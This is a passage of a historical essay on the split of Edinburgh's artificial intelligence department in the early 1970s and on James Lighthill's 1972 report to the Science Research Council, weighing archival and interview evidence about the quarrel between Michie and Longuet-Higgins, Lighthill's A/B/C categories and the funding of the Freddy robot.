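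Bushell's explanation, competition over computers and paperwork, fits the timing of the breakup. The founders had disagreed about the purpose of AI since the 1960s, but nobody had to take over the administration until Gregory left. Bushell is an archivist writing half a century later, and he draws on Longuet-Higgins's papers, which may favour one side. But Gregory confirms from his own experience that the administration was a burden.

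Blake, who arrived six years after the settlement, recounted a story that Longuet-Higgins was jealous of the attention Michie received. He had heard it by word of mouth and warned that it could be wrong. None of the interviewees who were in Edinburgh at the time repeats it, so it deserves little weight.

The breakup most likely had several of these causes. Michie and Longuet-Higgins wanted different things, and both were forceful. That might have mattered less if they could have worked separately, but they shared equipment and administration, and one of them was running a very large project. There is too little evidence to say which cause mattered most.

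Fleck also describes resentment from other departments. In the passage that Agar quotes, he attributes it to the concentration of talent in AI, the field's "surfeit of publicity" and, above all, its staff doing much more research than teaching while other departments had heavy teaching loads. This resentment could explain why people expected the university to break up the School, though not why Michie and Longuet-Higgins fell out. It also fits one of the changes made in 1974, when the new department, unlike the old one, agreed to teach undergraduates. Its first undergraduate course, on computational modelling, began in 1974–75.

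## The quarrel and the Lighthill report

While the Edinburgh professors argued, the Science Research Council (SRC) had to decide how much more AI research to pay for. In September 1971 its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, who had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent 39 days on his survey, charged £491.40 and sent Flowers the report on 23 March 1972, as Agar found in Lighthill's papers. The SRC first made it public in April 1973 in *Artificial intelligence* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which contains the report and four commentaries, two of them by Longuet-Higgins and Michie.

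### Why the SRC wanted a report

Howe writes that the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had learned of the discord among the senior staff at Edinburgh. Howe saw the discord at first hand, but he doesn't explain how the SRC heard of it, or how he knew that this was its reason for the review.

In his University of Edinburgh interview, Willshaw said the Lighthill inquiry began as a response to Michie's request for money for the robot. He had happened to see part of the proposal and remembered it as "extremely large", though he gave no figure. He thought Michie would probably have got the grant if he had been more modest. Willshaw was a young researcher in Longuet-Higgins's group at the time, so he had no inside knowledge of the SRC.

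Other evidence supports him, though. Lighthill explained in his introduction that the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research, from so many disciplines that it needed a general view of the field. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, also thought the report was meant to help the SRC decide on such requests. The robot was one expense, but Edinburgh and Sussex also wanted costly American computers. Bushell writes that the SRC was worried about the cost and about whether British AI was delivering what it had promised. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the machine most American AI researchers used, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online copy of the report and commentaries with a short history. Without one, a British group couldn't easily run American programs.

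Flowers also had doubts. In a September 1971 letter to Lighthill, which Agar quotes, he used the phrase "plausible charlatans". That sounds like a worry about researchers who promise too much, and a huge application from Michie could easily have prompted it. It has less to do with whether the professors got on. Agar concludes that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", so the report was less independent than it appeared.

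Lighthill heard about the quarrel while working on his report. Alan Cook, who chaired the School's steering committee, briefed him on the department's problems, and Lighthill wrote to Cook on 18 February 1972. Agar suggests that Cook, who was about to join Lighthill's university, could have been particularly frank. But Flowers had approached Lighthill five months before that letter, so the briefing can't explain why Flowers approached him.

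Michie thought that Flowers had gone behind the backs of his own experts. In his 1990 article, Michie pointed out that the SRC's Computing Science Committee had reviewed the subject and chosen machine intelligence as one of three topics for more support. He wrote that Flowers read this review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill "on a personal basis". Michie placed Lighthill's report after the published review, but the review came out in June 1972, three months after Lighthill had finished. Flowers may still have seen an early draft, and if he distrusted the committee's enthusiasm, he would have had a reason to ask an outsider.

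Lighthill's original report included two pages on individuals, which the SRC withheld. These pages prove that he assessed people as well as ideas, but not that Flowers hired him because those people were quarrelling.

In November 1982 Lighthill wrote to John Kingman, who chaired the SRC's successor, and blamed Michie for the difficulties at Edinburgh. He claimed that his report had allowed the university's main AI work to go on "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines", and said that Michael Swann, then head of the university, had taken the same view. The letter proves that by 1982 Lighthill saw Michie as the problem and was pleased with the outcome, but it is much weaker evidence of what Flowers wanted in 1971.

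Money was therefore probably the main reason for the report. The quarrel may have contributed, because the SRC could hardly rely on Edinburgh's advice about a large robot project when Edinburgh's professors disagreed about the project's value.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. His published text doesn't place the Edinburgh groups, but his definitions suggest where most of them would go:

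| Category | Purpose | Lighthill's examples | Likely Edinburgh work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advanced automation: machines that replace people in particular jobs | Reading handwriting, translation, factory assembly, proving theorems | Meltzer's automated reasoning |
| B | A "bridge" between A and C, mainly building robots | Hand-eye machines, chess, puzzles, stacking blocks | Michie's robot, Freddy |
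| C | Computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of memory, vision, language and parts of the brain | Longuet-Higgins's models of memory and language |

Lighthill argued that A and C had clear but very different aims. An engineer who wants to automate a job doesn't care whether the machine does it the way a person would, but that is a psychologist's main concern. Researchers in A therefore had more in common with control engineers, and researchers in C with psychologists and neurobiologists, than with each other. He thought only B could connect the two, by building machines that mimicked human abilities and passing on the lessons to both sides. Because he thought B was failing, he doubted that AI was a single field.

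Lighthill's main technical argument was about the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten choices at each step has a hundred possible sequences after two steps and a million after six, so faster computers do little to help. He saw no sign of a general-purpose program, and found that programs succeeded only when people had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. The best chess programs played like county club players in England, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had devised the formula for judging a position.

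Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest commentary, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. He didn't see why the need for human knowledge counted against category B, since one of its goals was to find good ways to put knowledge into programs. This is a strong reply to Lighthill's complaint about where the intelligence came from, but it doesn't show that the methods would work outside small, simple worlds. Sutherland accepted that nobody could know this yet.

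Lighthill's categories closely match the division at Edinburgh. He wrote that A and C, taken alone, were distinct enough for separate treatment in "research support, departmental organisation, etc". The university had separated its own groups not long before. Cook's briefing could have given Lighthill the idea, but Agar found an earlier source in Michie's report for the SRC on computing in 1964. Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation and advanced computer science at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his categories on Michie's diagram, directly or indirectly.

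Michie drew the dumbbell before Gregory and Longuet-Higgins came to Edinburgh, so the gap between the two kinds of research was older than the quarrel. The department was an attempt to bridge that gap.

The unpublished version of the report probably sorted the Edinburgh groups by category. In August 1972, Sutherland objected to a statement that a group at Edinburgh, presumably Longuet-Higgins's, was working in category C. The published text contains no such statement, and Lighthill said he had omitted all specific comments on British work from it. Sutherland would have put everything at Edinburgh in A or B, because he thought that research in C had to reproduce people's limitations and mistakes as well as their abilities.

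Freddy was a doubtful case too. Lighthill put factory assembly in category A, thought it might be one of the most promising areas in it, and mentioned a new £40 million Japanese programme. A robot that assembled toy cars could have passed for an early step towards factory assembly. But Michie justified Freddy as a way to develop a general theory of intelligence, which put it in the category Lighthill wanted to get rid of.

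### Two explanations of Lighthill's view

Agar traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed an important paper, on the noise made by moving air, for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. He also thought that a good school of applied mathematics needed some members in close contact with the places that used its work.

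The principle explains why Lighthill liked category A, but category C was basic science, and he accepted that its researchers wanted knowledge for its own sake, though he insisted that they stay close to experimental data about brains and behaviour. He seems to have wanted researchers to test their programs against something outside AI, whether a factory's needs or a psychologist's measurements. Michie was also more practical than the report suggests, as his software company shows. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about the company and ignored it.

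Fleck's 1982 study offers a different kind of explanation, which is that other departments resented AI. This resentment could explain why so many scientists were willing to believe Lighthill, but not why he divided AI as he did.

### The quarrel in print

In his commentary, Longuet-Higgins agreed with almost all of the report and disputed only Lighthill's preference for studying the brain's hardware over its software. He argued that to understand a computer you have to know about its programs as well as its circuits, and that the same is true of people. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for the study of thought and perception, which would draw on mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology. He thought AI's main scientific value was that it let researchers state a theory of thinking precisely and test it immediately by running it.

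Longuet-Higgins was much harsher about "machine intelligence", Michie's name for his subject. The SRC's computing review had grouped robots, theorem proving and several other topics under that heading because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. Longuet-Higgins replied that analytical chemistry would then count as machine intelligence too. He wrote that the review's hope of finding general principles "makes a hasty genuflection to scientific respectability". He didn't mention Michie, but general principles were Michie's chief justification for the robot.

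Bushell slightly overstates the case in placing Longuet-Higgins "firmly on Lighthill's side". Longuet-Higgins sympathised with Sutherland's proposal that B should stand for "basic" research, and thought there was room for work on problems that come up in many areas, such as how people instantly bring together a wide range of knowledge. Michie wanted to study much the same problem.

Michie rejected Lighthill's scheme altogether. He argued that a theory of intelligence connected A and C, and that robots were equipment for testing it. He again used his comparison with aerodynamics, which connects aeronautical engineering with the study of bird flight. Nobody, he argued, would call that science "Building Wind-tunnels". This is a good objection to Lighthill's definition of B, but Michie admitted that the equivalent science of intelligence was still "at a primitive stage". Lighthill could have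 answered that Michie wanted very expensive equipment and had little theory to show for it.

Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work without asking for their opinions. He implied that Lighthill hadn't even asked to see the robot, Freddy, when he visited Edinburgh. In 1990 Michie wrote instead that Lighthill had asked to see it but hadn't wanted anyone to run it or the project's leaders to explain it.

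The other two commentators were not much help to Michie. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland defended category B and wanted British researchers to have a PDP-10, but he thought much British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once, because Britain had too few first-class people.

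Michie had more support abroad. Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers at American institutions wrote to Flowers in May 1973. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether a person, an animal or a machine solves them. But he also thought too many researchers in his own field got a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked.

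In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate about the report at the Royal Institution in London (available through AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV*, 2017). The programme was billed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy, Michie and Gregory opposed Lighthill. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy began by complaining that Lighthill had not recognised the study of "intellectual mechanisms" even as an idea to be refuted.

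Gregory had less to gain from the debate than Michie did. He had left Edinburgh three years earlier, and he studied perception, which Lighthill approved of. His support for Michie shows that a scientist mainly interested in the mind could still think robots were worth building, and that not everyone who had come to Edinburgh to study the mind agreed with Longuet-Higgins.

### The "shotgun divorce"

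Michie's 1990 article accuses Lighthill of causing a "shotgun divorce" between the researchers who studied the mind and those who built intelligent machines. At Edinburgh, the separation came first:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Gregory leaves Edinburgh |
| Probably 1971 | The university divides the department into separate units |
| September 1971 | Flowers writes to Lighthill |
| March 1972 | Lighthill submits his report |
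| February 1973 | Freddy's funding ends |
| April 1973 | The SRC publishes the report |
| 1974 | The university abolishes the School; Longuet-Higgins leaves |

So the report can't have broken up the department. In the SRC's volume, Michie still gave his address as the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, but this must be a slip or an old habit, since Longuet-Higgins gave his as the Theoretical Psychology Unit.

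Michie could fairly reply that he was talking about British AI as a whole. He listed Edinburgh's separate units in the same article, and he thought that the mixing of ideas between them made the place so productive. People in separate units can still work together, and the junior researchers seem to have done so.

His own commentary from 1973 is harder to reconcile with the accusation. In it he recommended that the SRC's Engineering Board fund the work closer to A and its Science Board the work closer to C, which he thought would "avoid embarrassment, and reflect scientific reality". By 1990 he was arguing that cooperation between the two sides was the essence of AI, though he may have thought that they could cooperate while drawing on different budgets.

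The report may have had more influence on the settlement of 1974. Bushell thinks that Longuet-Higgins's decision not to defend the Edinburgh work probably hastened his move to Sussex. Lighthill claimed in his 1982 letter that the report had created the atmosphere in which the university could reorganise. That is possible, since the university's review began in about 1973, after the report had started to circulate. But Howe attributes the review to continuing tensions between senior staff, which predated the report.

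### Money and staff after the report

After the report, the SRC funded categories A and C separately, which left the robot without an obvious source of money. Michie dates the end of its funding to February 1973, before the report was public. Government departments had been circulating copies informally, and Michie had obtained a leaked one. Work on Freddy continued for a while. The toy assembly came later that year, and Williams and colleagues date the second version of the robot to 1973–1976.

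Willshaw recalled that the robotics researchers' funding wasn't renewed and that they got jobs elsewhere. Michie wrote that most of the AI scientists who lost their livelihoods found places overseas, although he gave no numbers.

Williams and colleagues describe the years after the report as lean ones for British AI, and say that by 1979 the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff. The report was only part of the reason, since Burstall and Plotkin moved to computer science that year. The clearest sign of hard times is that the department was no bigger than when it started in 1974.

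Some research at Edinburgh did well in these years. Willshaw thought that other fields had "more time and space to breathe" without the big robotics project. One of them was automated reasoning, although Lighthill had listed theorem proving among AI's disappointments. At Edinburgh, David Warren developed a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. The British government responded to the Japanese project in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which paid for research in advanced information technology. With its help, Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to fifteen.
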